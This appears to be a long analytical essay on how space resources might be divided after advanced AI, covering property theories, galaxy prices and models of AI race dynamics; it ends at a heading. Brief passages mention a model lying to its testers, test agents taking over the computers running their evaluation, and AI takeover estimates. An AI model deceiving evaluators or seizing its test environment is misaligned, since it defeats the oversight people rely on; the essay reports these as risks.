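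Antarctica is another partial exception. In 1959, the seven countries that claimed parts of it and five others signed a treaty that froze the claims and reserved the continent for peaceful purposes. The treaty has lasted for more than sixty years, but the signatories gave up little, because mining under the ice would have been prohibitively expensive. Space was protected in the same way while nobody could profit from it. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025), which argues for keeping space a commons, says that corporate lobbying is already eroding that status.

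These cases are too few to give a probability, and most involved land where people already lived, whereas asteroids, as far as anyone knows, have no inhabitants who could be dispossessed or resist. Still, the parties who could reach a territory, or whose consent the others needed, usually wrote the rules. The same happened in the early space age, when, as Freeman (2025) describes, the dominance of the Soviet Union and the United States gave them exceptional influence over how later arrivals would use space. Weak parties did best when they had a veto, or when a rule that helped them required the strong to give up very little.

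### Generosity by the powerful

Space resources are so plentiful that the strong might be able to give generously and still keep almost everything. Alexander thinks powerful AI would create a large enough surplus to satisfy everyone. Rich countries now give about 0.3% of their national income in foreign aid. If whoever controlled the 10 billion reachable galaxies gave the same fraction in equal shares to the eight billion people now alive, each person would get about 375 million stars.

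This may be the strongest objection to the more pessimistic forecasts. It requires only that some of the winners be about as generous as governments are today, and it doesn't depend on a court, a treaty or exceptional altruism. The charitable pledge by Anthropic's founders would go much further, if they keep it.

However, the winners may not be typical people. Someone who would be satisfied with one galaxy has little reason to fight for a billion, and in Nash's example the easily satisfied party gets the smaller share. The contest therefore tends to favour people and governments that want more. Some of them might want more for good causes, but even a kind person with a plan for every galaxy would have none to spare for people with other plans. Rivalry could also make a modest government keep resources it didn't need, for fear that a rival would use anything it gave away.

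People may not keep what they are given, either. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* cites this as a warning against giving everyone claims on space that they can sell.

Generosity is therefore a good reason to expect that people without power might get something, perhaps enough for an extremely comfortable life, but a weaker reason to expect them to have a say. The donors would decide how much to give, to whom and on what conditions. If they later changed the terms, people with no fallback could not object.

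## How a division by power would treat people unfairly

Even if the winners gave everyone alive in 2040 a star system, many people would call the division unfair. Some would object to the procedure, because a few dozen people had decided everything, and others to the result, because those few had kept billions of galaxies for themselves.

A fair procedure can have an unequal result. If three heirs agree to draw lots for a house, two get nothing but have little reason to complain. If the eldest instead takes the house by force, sells it and shares the money equally, the result is fair, but the other two get their shares only because the eldest chooses to give them.

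### Having no say

Most people already have no part in decisions about space. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* describes how plans to put AI computing in orbit exclude the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Three American companies are working on orbital computing. SpaceX plans a million satellites, Google wants to launch about 80 by 2027, and the startup Starcloud trained an AI model in space in December 2025. President Trump declared in a November 2026 proclamation that "the nation that leads in space will shape the future of humanity", but only Americans could vote for or against him (quoted in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*).

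But people don't normally need a stranger's permission to use something that nobody owns. They pick wild mushrooms without asking everyone else, and permission seems even less necessary for a galaxy that a probe will reach in ten billion years. The solar system is different because a company or country that controlled most of its energy and machinery could use them to make weapons. Everyone on Earth would then live under a power that most of them had never chosen. The complaint is therefore strongest about the nearest resources, which are a tiny fraction of the total.

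### Being rich or in office at the right moment

If the same technology had arrived in 1900, Britain and a few other empires would have divided space. If it had arrived in 1985, the Soviet Union would have had a large share and China a small one. If it arrives in 2040, the American negotiator will probably be whoever won the 2036 presidential election, and voters might have chosen that person for reasons unrelated to space, such as the price of groceries.

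Luck affects nearly all property, and the founders of AI companies can reply that they also worked hard and took risks. That may justify a fortune, but it's harder to see how it justifies a million galaxies, which the founders didn't make. The engineers who built the Moon rockets in the 1960s also did difficult and useful work, and they got a salary and a pension. Much of the difference between their reward and the founders' would come from when each group worked.

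### A result that nobody can correct

If the division were permanent, people couldn't correct unfairness later, as they usually do through taxes, land reform or revolution. Permanence isn't unfair in itself, since it would also protect a fair division. Forethought's *Better Futures* argues that lasting path-dependence, in which early events have a permanent influence, is likely to arrive soon, because people will have more control over the future and face less disruption. On Earth, owners die, heirs quarrel and new inventions ruin old industries. An owner who never aged and had AI guards that never changed sides would face little of this disruption.

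Even a pleasant version of this division might feel stifling. Astral Codex Ten quotes the blog No Set Gauge, whose best case is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where the only outlets left for ambition are local social and political games.

Similar predictions have failed before. Karl Marx expected wages to fall and capital to pile up until the system broke down. Goldstein and Salib point out that wages are now far higher than in his day, inequality is lower and more people share political power, and they credit liberal institutions for these changes. But the workers Marx wrote about could strike, because their employers needed them. People whose labour nobody needs would have only their votes, so the precedent is more encouraging for the years before full automation than for the years after it.

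An AI that cared about humanity's interests might correct the division on its own, but a commenter on *on owning galaxies* thinks an AI whose training went well would more likely follow its developer's written specification.

### People and minds that don't exist yet

Every galaxy might already be claimed by the time later generations are born. Equal shares for the eight billion people now alive wouldn't help those generations much, because they would still depend on inheritance and gifts.

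The way people divide space will influence who meets whom and which children they have. Someone who grew up in the year 2500 in a galaxy that one family owned would probably never have existed under a different division, so they can't easily claim that the actual division made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It weakens the case for compensation but doesn't excuse the people who choose the division. A government that buried leaking waste under the site of a future town would act wrongly, even if burying it elsewhere would have changed who later lived there.

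Digital minds, meaning software that has experiences, may also be absent from the bargaining. Nobody knows whether such minds are possible, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts both them and space governance among its grand challenges. If they are possible, most inhabitants of space may be digital, since software fits in a small probe and needs no air or food. A division that treated them as machinery would then leave out most of those it affected. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) warns that liberalism protects only those it includes.

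Giving each mind an equal share would create a new problem, because a mind that copied itself a million times overnight could claim a million shares. One suggestion is to count the copies as one owner. But copies that had lived apart for a century would have different memories and friends, so making them split one share would also be unfair.

### Four theories of first ownership

These complaints are weak if whoever reaches a resource first becomes its owner. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether that is so, mostly with farmland in mind.

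John Locke gave the classic defence of first ownership in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He argued that the Earth belongs to everyone at first, but people own their labour, so a person who gathers apples or farms an unused field comes to own them. This holds only if "enough, and as good" remains for others. He also thought nobody should take more than they can use before it spoils.

The first company to mine an asteroid would easily meet Locke's condition of leaving enough for others, since there are millions more. Larger claims are harder to defend. There are about 10 billion reachable galaxies and eight billion people, or one and a quarter galaxies each, so anyone who took a thousand would leave less than that for each of the others. Locke counted a servant's work as the master's, so he might have accepted a claim based on the work of robots, but that claim would depend on owning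 the robots, with hardly any labour by the owner. His rule against waste helps the early settler a little, because starlight that nobody collects is wasted.

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), doubted that labour could settle how much someone owns. He asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He kept a weaker form of Locke's condition, under which people may take something unowned if nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed free for everyone to use, or if they compensate anyone who does. So nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. But someone could take a million galaxies, because people who would never have reached them lose nothing.

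The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Nozick compares private ownership only with leaving a resource in common use. Imagine two villagers who each get 10 sacks of grain a year from common land. One fences it off, organises the work better, keeps 25 sacks and gives the second villager 11. By Nozick's test this is fair, since 11 is more than 10. Yet the second villager could have fenced the land first and kept the 25, or they could have run it together and had 18 each. Much the same objection applies to a country that takes the asteroid belt and gives the others slightly more than they would have had if no one had taken it.

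Even Nozick would reject much of a division by power, because he thought people could justly acquire property only without force or fraud. A state that won a quarter of space by threatening to sabotage its rival's data centres would have no right to that quarter. Neither would a state that got everything by shooting down other countries' rockets.

Thomas Paine argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that land was originally common property, so a farmer owns the improvements to a field but owes everyone else rent for the land. He proposed using this rent to pay every person £15 at the age of 21. By the same reasoning, a space miner would keep the value added by the mining machines and owe rent for the raw asteroid. If robots could build more robots at almost no cost, most of the value would come from scarce matter, energy and good locations rather than from the machines, so the miner would owe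 most of the proceeds to everyone else.

Under a stricter kind of common ownership, nobody could use a resource without the other owners' consent, which would give people without rockets the veto they lack. In the earlier example of Nash's rule, a third group got nothing without a veto and about 13 of 100 units with one. But if each of eight billion people held a veto, nobody could do anything, so governments would have to hold the vetoes, including governments that aren't accountable to their people.

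In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that giving each person a share according to his bargaining power, or "threat advantage", is not a conception of justice. He was responding to another philosopher, Richard Braithwaite, who had used bargaining theory to divide evenings between a trumpeter and a pianist who could hear each other practise. Braithwaite gave the trumpeter roughly three evenings for every two of the pianist's, because the trumpeter minded less if they both played at once.

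Rawls asked instead what rules people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their wealth, talents or generation. They wouldn't know whether they were a founder of Anthropic, a farmer in Malawi or someone living long after 2040. Rawls thought they would insist on equal basic liberties and accept economic inequality only where it helped the worst-off.

Rawls's rule allows unequal shares when they leave the worst-off with more. Suppose space could be divided in three ways. The first gives everyone 100 units, the second gives 1% of people 10,000 units each and everyone else 50, and the third gives 1% of people 1,000 each and everyone else 120. The third is best under Rawls's rule because its smallest share is the largest of the three. The economist John Harsanyi thought people behind the veil would instead choose the division with the highest average welfare. If every unit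 mattered equally to everyone, that would be the second, which averages about 150 units per person. Rawls meant his principles for a single society and didn't apply them to the whole world, but Charles Beitz later argued that representatives of different countries behind a similar veil would agree to share natural resources.

None of these theories gives anyone a larger share for being good at making threats. They differ most about someone who takes a huge share peacefully and makes everyone else rich too, which is close to the case people argued about when Plan A came out.

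### The dispute over AI 2040's epilogue

In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, people receive claims on space resources and may sell them. The rich buy up other people's galaxies, so the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI permanently determines how space is divided. The planners treat this as a tolerable flaw in an otherwise wonderful future, because even the poorest people are rich by 2026 standards. They also sketch a plan to reserve 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically.

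*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a critical essay on the epilogue, argues that the planners underestimate what the inequality would mean. If lifespan depends on energy, someone with one galaxy would live about a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand, because of who happened to be rich when AI arrived. The critic still likes most of Plan A, places it in the best 5% of futures to expect, and would be grateful to get it.

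A human body runs on about 100 watts. If someone could fuse all the hydrogen in a galaxy's 100 billion stars and store the energy, it would keep one body going for roughly 10<sup>46</sup> years, and the energy from a thousand galaxies would last 10<sup>49</sup> years. Those figures assume that matter lasts that long. Some theories predict that protons eventually decay, in which case the owner's body and computers might fall apart long before the energy ran out. The additional galaxies would then let the owner think faster or have more company, but would add few years of life.

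People may also not want that much. A commenter on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* expects the universe to contain enough to satisfy their every selfish desire almost at once, and would leave the rest for the welfare of other minds. If most owners are like that, the rich would lose very little by giving away most of their galaxies, so it's hard to defend letting them keep everything. But if each further galaxy does mean more life, the inequality is as serious as the critic thinks. In both cases, the planners' point that everyone is rich doesn't justify the holdings.

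The critic also points out that people in rich countries still die of poverty, for example because they have no home or can't get medicine. This comparison is weaker, because people with a galaxy each would have plenty of medicine, and the only shortage the critic names is of energy in the very distant future. A more practical worry is that politicians might remember that a permanent underclass is acceptable but forget the condition that everyone in it must be rich.

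Alexander worries much less about oligarchs in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks AI will most likely bring either annihilation or limitless abundance, with only a "tiny shoreline" of possibilities in between where a few people capture everything. Even then, he jokes, the worst case is owning a terraformed (made habitable) moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. Alexander has a fair point about how little of a galaxy anyone needs, but in his scenario much would depend on one man keeping a promise that no court could enforce.

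### What a galaxy might cost

The epilogue assumes that its richest characters can afford all those galaxies. In early 2026, Thomas Kwa estimated that an average galaxy would sell for the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today, though he called this a weakly held guess.

The upper figure comes from dividing all the world's assets, about $500 trillion, by the 20 billion Milky Ways' worth of matter within reach, since buyers as a group couldn't pay more than everything they own. Counting only the $260 trillion that people could readily invest lowers the price to $13,000. The lower figure, $250, comes from dividing $5 trillion, about 1% of the world's assets, the same way. If all the galaxies together sold for less than that 1%, some later government would probably declare the sale unfair and cancel it, or shoot down the buyers' probes.

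At the upper price, a person with the world's average wealth of about $60,000 could buy about two and a half galaxies. Someone with $5,000 could buy a fifth of one, and someone with no savings could buy none. Elon Musk could buy 28 million with his stake in SpaceX, worth around $700 billion.

A lower price for galaxies wouldn't make the division fairer. At $250 each, the person with $5,000 could buy 20, but Musk could buy 2.8 billion, or 14% of those within reach. The price would fall that low only if most people had little interest in galaxies, and the few who did would then get nearly all of them. And $250 is almost three months' income for someone who lives on $3 a day.

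The price also affects whether the rich would end up with the claims in the epilogue. One commenter on Plan A doubts that there is enough money on Earth to persuade most people to sell. The commenter is right if the price is near the top of Kwa's range, where buying every claim would take all the wealth in the world. Near the bottom, it would take 1% of that wealth, which a few thousand billionaires could pay.

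Kwa's range is in today's money because Kwa assumes that savings will grow as fast as the world's total wealth, but many people's savings would grow more slowly. If total wealth grew 20% a year for fourteen years while a bank account grew 5%, the account's owner would need to start with about six and a half times as much as Kwa estimates to afford the same galaxy. *Dos Capital* discusses a scenario in which such gaps keep widening until the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, approaches 1, the level at which one owner has everything.

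Galaxies would also differ in price. By the time a probe arrived at the farthest galaxies it could reach, the expansion of the universe would have put Earth out of reach, so the owner could never bring anything home. Landymore mocks Aschenbrenner's plan to save up for galaxies because it ignores the speed of light. Buyers who cared about visits or trade would pay more for nearby galaxies than for distant ones, so the poor would be left with galaxies from which no one could return.

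### Equal shares in the wrong hands

Equal shares also have a serious problem, since some people would do terrible things with them. If countries received shares according to population, the Chinese government would control about one in six of the reachable galaxies. Giving the shares directly to citizens might not change much, because a dictator could order people to hand them over.

Private owners could be dangerous too. If one person in a thousand wanted to use a galaxy to make others suffer, equal shares would give those people about 10 million galaxies. Forethought warns that one misguided or malevolent civilisation could cause far more suffering than factory farming does on Earth, and that its neighbours might not be able to stop it.

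But a division by power wouldn't reduce that danger unless the powerful were better than average. If one randomly chosen person owned everything, all 10 billion galaxies would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of going to someone cruel, so the expected number owned by cruel people would still be 10 million. And the people who win struggles for power are not a random sample, since some of history's winners were much crueller than the people they ruled.

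The danger is therefore a better argument for limiting what owners may do than for giving some people more than others. Similarly, anyone who passes a test may drive, but nobody may drive drunk. The epilogue forbids slavery and torture everywhere, and Forethought's "nightwatchman" on each probe would enforce a similar ban on astronomical suffering. But Forethought would probably oppose nightwatchmen without strong guarantees that they would enforce only a narrow set of rules. Someone would also have to decide what counts as torture, especially of digital minds, and according to the Space Governance Plan, this might take a lot of thought by superintelligent AI.

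A ban on cruelty wouldn't stop people from wasting their shares. One commenter on Plan A didn't want to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics, partly because so much of the good that could have happened there never would. The commenter seemed to count all the world's Muslims, a quarter of humanity, among the fanatics. People can easily turn a worry about misuse into a reason to exclude anyone whose way of life they dislike, and those deciding whom to exclude would often get the excluded people's shares.

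Good advice might make owners wiser. A reader of the critical essay expects many people to enhance their minds, consult AI systems a hundred times smarter than themselves, and probably manage their resources well. Others might refuse the help for a million years, and the reader isn't sure that refusing would be wrong.

### If everyone is very well off

If everyone received a dividend like Plan A's, around $1 million a year, plus a galaxy or even just a moon, they would have less reason to resent someone else's luck in 1998 or 2026. The complaint about timing would still be true, but it would matter about as much as a millionaire's complaint that a neighbour had inherited more. It would be serious only if the critic is right that each additional galaxy provides additional life.

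Having no say would matter just as much as before. Dickens argues that people will keep their civil liberties after superintelligence only if whoever controls the AI allows it. Today, the most powerful person in the world has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful, and that rough balance helps protect everyone else. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could start at any time. A rich person whose house, income and medical care depend on an owner they can't remove is in a similar position, however kind the owner is. Permanence makes this worse, because a kind owner might change over a million years or hand control to someone who isn't kind.

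Future people and digital minds have the strongest remaining complaint, because "everyone is well off" usually refers only to people alive at the time of the division. Those who own the galaxies could make eight billion people rich and still fill the galaxies with workers who have feelings but no wages, vote or way to leave.

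## How expecting a division by power could undermine cooperation

Expecting a division by power could harm the winners as well as everyone else. The Space Governance Plan warns that people would compete for power during the intelligence explosion, trying to enlarge their own future shares instead of making the future safer.

Suppose a company leader expects to end up with 1% of space resources, but there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves nobody with anything. The leader's expected share is then 0.8%. Removing the risk would raise it to 1%, while doubling the company's share would raise it to 1.6%. Even if the methods that doubled the share also doubled the risk to 40%, the leader's expected share would still rise to 1.2%. Everyone else would face the added risk too, and would get a smaller share if no catastrophe happened.

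Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that AI with the wrong goals will cause human extinction at 10% to 30%, so a 20% danger is within their range. This view isn't extreme among AI safety researchers, but scientists in general are far from agreeing on it, as Qubit notes.

Ordinary people may compete for position too. A critic of Plan A's epilogue describes the arrival of advanced AI as the point after which everyone keeps whatever they hold. Until then, each person has reason to grab as much as possible, by making reckless bets, cutting corners and opposing any safety measure that might delay a payday. The critic sees an early sign of this in online jokes about escaping the "permanent underclass". Jokes are weak evidence of what people will do, but an engineer whose savings are mostly shares in an AI company already has a personal reason to want the company to move quickly.

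### Racing, secrecy and first strikes

A party can gain bargaining power by building advanced AI before its rivals do, and it may want to for unselfish reasons. Someone who wants to fill the galaxies with happy people has as much reason to keep those galaxies from a rival as someone who just wants to own them. The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of the leading companies understand the dangers of the race and carry on anyway, perhaps because they see themselves as a lesser evil than Xi Jinping or a rival chief executive. This reasoning is more tempting to people who expect space resources to be divided by power.

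A party that is gaining ground also has reason to oppose a pause. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander expects China to accept a deal partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. By the same reasoning, the United States would be giving up its lead. It would also have to accept foreign inspectors, who would learn where its data centres are and might learn how its best models work. A government that expects its AI to give it bargaining power later will be reluctant to let the other side inspect that AI.

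Secrecy makes research less safe. Kokotajlo says in an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that companies hoard secrets for competitive reasons and to protect their image. Suppose a company discovers that its newest model lies to the people testing it. Publishing this would help others look for the same fault, but it might also attract regulators, and rivals would learn that the company was about to lose several months. If the company says nothing, its rivals may make the same mistake.

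A government that is falling behind in a race to build superintelligence might attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and governments know it. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, because it could destroy their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. They might launch a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, perhaps even with small nuclear weapons, hoping that the American response would be limited too.

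Katzke and Futerman think a state could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, couldn't detect the project or believed they might still win. A project of this size would be very hard to hide. If the rivals believe they might win, the race must be close, which leaves the leader little time for precautions. A long lead gives the leader that time but also gives its rivals a reason to attack.

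People inside the leading company or government may also fight one another. On a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Kokotajlo says a company that lets its AI improve itself at full speed is making a "power grab", because a chief executive with an obedient army of superintelligences might be able to control the US government. Nuclear weapons never raised this worry, since a president can't use them to win an election. If founders, directors and officials expect that whoever instructs the AI will decide everyone's shares, each has reason to try to gain control of it first and to distrust a colleague who proposes waiting.

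### A model of the contest

A small model shows how strong the incentive to compete could be. There are *n* identical parties, and each chooses how much effort, *x*, to put into competing. Their total effort, *X*, is also the probability of a catastrophe that leaves nobody with anything. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, each party gets the fraction *x*/*X* of the resources. A party can therefore expect

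(1 − *X*) × *x*/*X*.

More effort gives a party a larger share but makes it less likely that there will be anything to share. Each party does best where these two effects balance, which happens when *x* = *X*(1 − *X*). Adding this up over all *n* parties gives *X* = *nX*(1 − *X*), so

*X* = (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Two parties therefore face a 50% risk of catastrophe, and four face a 75% risk. With two parties, each can expect only a quarter of the resources, although each could have had half without danger if neither had competed.

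Neither party gains by holding back alone. When each puts in an effort of 0.25, the risk is 50% and each can expect 25% of the resources. If one cuts its effort to 0.1, the risk falls to 35%, but its expected amount falls to 19% while the other party's rises to 46%.

Now suppose the parties fix a fraction *s* of the resources in advance, in equal shares, and compete only for the rest. Each party can then expect (1 − *X*) × (*s*/*n* + (1 − *s*)*x*/*X*), and the same reasoning gives

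*X* = *a*/(1 + *a*), where *a* = (1 − *s*)(*n* − 1).

| Number of parties | Nothing fixed in advance | Half fixed | Nine-tenths fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% risk | 33% | 9% |
| 4 | 75% | 60% | 23% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 47% |

Dividing only a small part of space resources equally would do little to reduce the risk. Plan A's epilogue reserves a tenth of them for altruists, and splitting that tenth equally instead would lower the risk for two parties only from 50% to 47%. A prize for altruism might do more, because it could reward people for not racing, but the critic of the epilogue expects most people to keep accumulating wealth and some to learn to fake altruism.

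If the parties fix the whole division in advance, nobody has a reason to compete, because competing can't increase anyone's share. This is as true of a 90:10 split as of a 50:50 one. The party with a tenth may have good reason to call the split unfair, but competing would only make it more likely to lose its tenth. In this model, the danger comes entirely from letting shares depend on power that the parties can still gain.

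Both parties would still have to agree to an unequal split. Two equal rivals can each expect a quarter of the resources from the contest, so both would be better off with any binding split between 75:25 and 25:75. A party offered a tenth would refuse and compete.

In the model, if each unit of effort carried half as much risk, the parties would put in twice as much effort and face the same 50% risk. Real companies would run short of money, chips and engineers long before that, so safer methods probably would help them. The model also assumes that the parties care only about resources. Its percentages are therefore much too crude to use as estimates of the danger from AI, but it explains why rivals who all understand the danger might still create it.

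### Why rivals may be unable to fix shares in advance

Two sides may fail to agree on a fixed division even when it would be better for both. The political scientist James Fearon examined the same problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting is costly, so there should nearly always be a peaceful settlement that both governments prefer. Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments might fail to reach one. They may know things about their own strength that the other side doesn't, and have reason to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because everyone knows that a party that later grows stronger could break it.

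Suppose two countries are dividing 100 units of resources. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning everything and would lose the equivalent of 10 units in the fighting, so each could expect 40. Both would do better by agreeing to take 50 each. But one country's AI is improving so quickly that in a year that country will have a 90% chance of winning. It could then expect 80 from a fight, so it would accept nothing less in an agreement. Its rival would get at most 20 by waiting, so it does better to attack now and expect 40.

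The rising country would gladly promise to keep to a 50:50 split, since it prefers that to a war today. Its rival can't rely on the promise because nobody could enforce it a year later. In a dispute over farmland, the rising country could hand over some of the land immediately as compensation, but it can't do that with an asteroid that neither country can reach yet.

The record of such situations is mixed. In 1914, some German generals argued for war before Russia completed an expansion of its army, due to finish in 1917. But the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it let the Soviet Union catch up, although some Americans wanted to attack first. An attack on data centres might tempt a government more than a war with the Soviet Union did, particularly if hackers could carry it out without killing anyone.

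In an intelligence explosion, power could shift within months, leaving little time to build trust. Plan A is meant to limit the shift itself. The United States and China would agree to confine AI-driven economic growth to special zones that both can monitor, and countries would limit their growth to one doubling a year by trading permits for computing power. If the agreement collapsed, the world would by then have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so a new race would go much faster than the old one. Kokotajlo therefore wants the parties to respond to a collapse by destroying the data centres they built under the agreement.

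Destroying the best data centres of a country that broke the agreement would leave it with less to gain from cheating. But the country would be unlikely to destroy them itself, so its rivals would have to be able to do it. Each side would then depend on a threat of sabotage that might fail.

### What race models and games have found

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) is an early mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams start with different levels of ability, and each chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the fastest team wins. The winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team dislikes another team's victory. It ranges from none, where a team is equally happy whoever succeeds, to full, where a team considers a rival's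 success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's abilities, the leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead divided by the enmity between teams. If it took more, the second team would cut its own precautions and overtake it. Suppose the precautions needed for complete safety would take a year of work, and the leader is three months ahead. With full enmity, the leader takes a quarter of them, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If each team thinks a rival's safe victory is half as good as its own, the leader can take half of them, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each team thinks a rival's safe victory is three-quarters as good, the leader can take all of them and be completely safe.

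In that model, a division by power would increase enmity because the losers could expect little. A fixed division would reduce enmity because a team would keep its share even if another team finished first. Having more teams can also increase the danger, as in the contest model.

Surprisingly, the danger in the model also increases as the teams know more about their own and one another's abilities. But these teams have no way to enforce an agreement, whereas Plan A would make all AI research public partly so that governments can check that companies are obeying safety rules. The result is therefore a better argument against publishing everything before such rules exist than against Plan A.

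In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues modelled a population of competing developers who copy whichever strategies succeed. When cutting corners is very likely to cause a disaster, developers learn to be careful on their own. When a disaster is unlikely, cutting corners is better for everyone because the benefits arrive sooner. The problem is the middle range, where everyone would be better off if all were careful but careless developers still win. An extinction risk of 10% to 30% may well fall in this range, though the model's numbers come from its designers' assumptions.

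People have also played out such races in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies and decide what to develop and which agreements to make. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the game's world, and good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong incentives to compete. Players reached international agreements but often had trouble making them hold.

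The evidence from these games is limited because it comes from the impressions of the people who ran them, with no comparison group. The same people designed rules that made racing dangerous, so it is not surprising that racing often ended badly. The difficulty that players had in keeping their agreements, even when they understood the danger, is more informative, but they had only a few hours to build trust and lost nothing real when they failed.

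In the show of hands that Qubit reported, Kokotajlo asked more directly what companies would do. The typical answers were that the leading company would have a three-month lead and would give up a third of it for safety, which would leave one month for extra safety work. Kokotajlo thinks making superintelligence safe would probably take more than a year.

The audience's view was more pessimistic than the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the leader can spend its whole lead on precautions and still win. A real leader can't be sure how far ahead it is, so it may keep some of its lead in reserve. But a show of hands is a rough measure of opinion. People can see how their neighbours vote, most of this audience didn't work at leading companies, and those who did were predicting what a company would do, which might not be their decision.

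### Whether shared danger would outweigh rivalry

Rivals might cooperate because a catastrophe would kill them too. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only if it thinks the other will. Inspections can solve a trust dilemma because neither side has a reason to race once it can see that the other is holding back. They would not solve a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing even if it is sure the other will hold back.

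Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive and are not trying to expand. A large prize for the winner could change the result. Suppose a state values its survival at 100 and owning all space resources at another 100, and racing alone carries a 20% risk of catastrophe.

| What the state can win | Value if neither side races | Value of racing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 100 | 80 |
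| Survival and space, with all of space going to the winner | 150 | 160 |
| Survival and space, with half of space guaranteed to each side | 150 | 120 |

When only survival is at stake, the two sides face a trust dilemma in which each prefers mutual restraint. If the winner takes all of space, each would rather race while the other holds back, so inspections are no longer enough and an agreement would also need penalties. Guaranteeing each side's share restores the trust dilemma. With these numbers, the prize changes the result only if a state values it more than about two-thirds as much as its own survival. Few governments probably value distant galaxies that much, but some might value lasting control of the solar system enough, because it could also decide whether they survive.

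The contest model gives a similar result. If two parties each value survival as much as owning everything in space, the risk falls from 50% to 25%. If they value survival nine times as much, the risk falls to 5%. Shared danger can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but parties who value survival highly may still accept a risk that would horrify everyone else.

The parties also have to agree on how great the danger is. Suppose one of two parties in the original contest thinks the risk is only half what it really is. It competes twice as hard as its more worried rival, which raises the true risk from 50% to 67%. It also gets two-thirds of whatever survives, because it underestimated the danger.

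Expert warnings might reduce such disagreements. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so companies can't easily dismiss him as an outsider. He bases his estimate on evidence about how AI systems behave, including a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation, so its match with the contest model's 50% is a coincidence.

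That month, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI progress. According to the letter, reproduced in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. This is good evidence that many people inside the race would like a way out, but weaker evidence that they would take one, because the letter asks only for the means to slow down later, and signing it did not reduce any company's lead.

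Kokotajlo's favourite precedent is the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two had been close to enemies until 1941, then spent years planning a war together while the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project. But the alliance fell apart soon after the common enemy was defeated, and where the Red Army stood largely decided which Eastern European countries came under Soviet control. Fear of AI might hold rivals together in the same way until they believed they had made it safe, which is when dividing space would become most tempting. Plan A puts the chance that something like its plan will happen at only 5% to 20%.

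Governments sometimes accept danger even to their own people. In *The tragedy of the orbital commons*, Salter (2026) recalls having written, about a decade ago, that deliberate attacks on spacecraft were unlikely enough to ignore because they would damage a country's reputation. Five years later, Russia blew up one of its own satellites, creating more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their capsules for two hours.

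### Whether space is too remote to matter

Most of the present race would continue without space resources, because today's leaders compete over chips, markets and elections. A president in office for four years has little reason to think about a galaxy that a probe will take ten billion years to reach. There is no sign that any government or company has rejected a safety measure to keep a future claim on space resources.

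Leaders already care about space close to Earth. In September 2026, the US Air Force Secretary said publicly that the United States has weapons in orbit, after decades of official vagueness. Forethought's podcast with Parrack and Davidson discusses whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence, and why that possibility could influence a bargain between the United States and China even if no space race happens. A general with no interest in asteroid mining could therefore still refuse an agreement that limited rockets or orbital factories.

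Some people in AI also think much further ahead than politicians do. The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has talked about saving up to buy galaxies, was also an early advocate of an American race to superintelligence. A few such people could matter if they lead companies or advise governments. And an official who ignores the asteroid belt in 2026 might think about it constantly once robots could start mining it within a year.

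Remoteness also limits how much an agreement about space could achieve. If a leader cares equally about space and about power on Earth, agreeing on how to divide space settles only half of what that leader is competing for, and the leader would still have reason to race for the other half. In the contest model, such an agreement reduces the risk for two parties from 50% to 33%.

### Offering the strong a larger share

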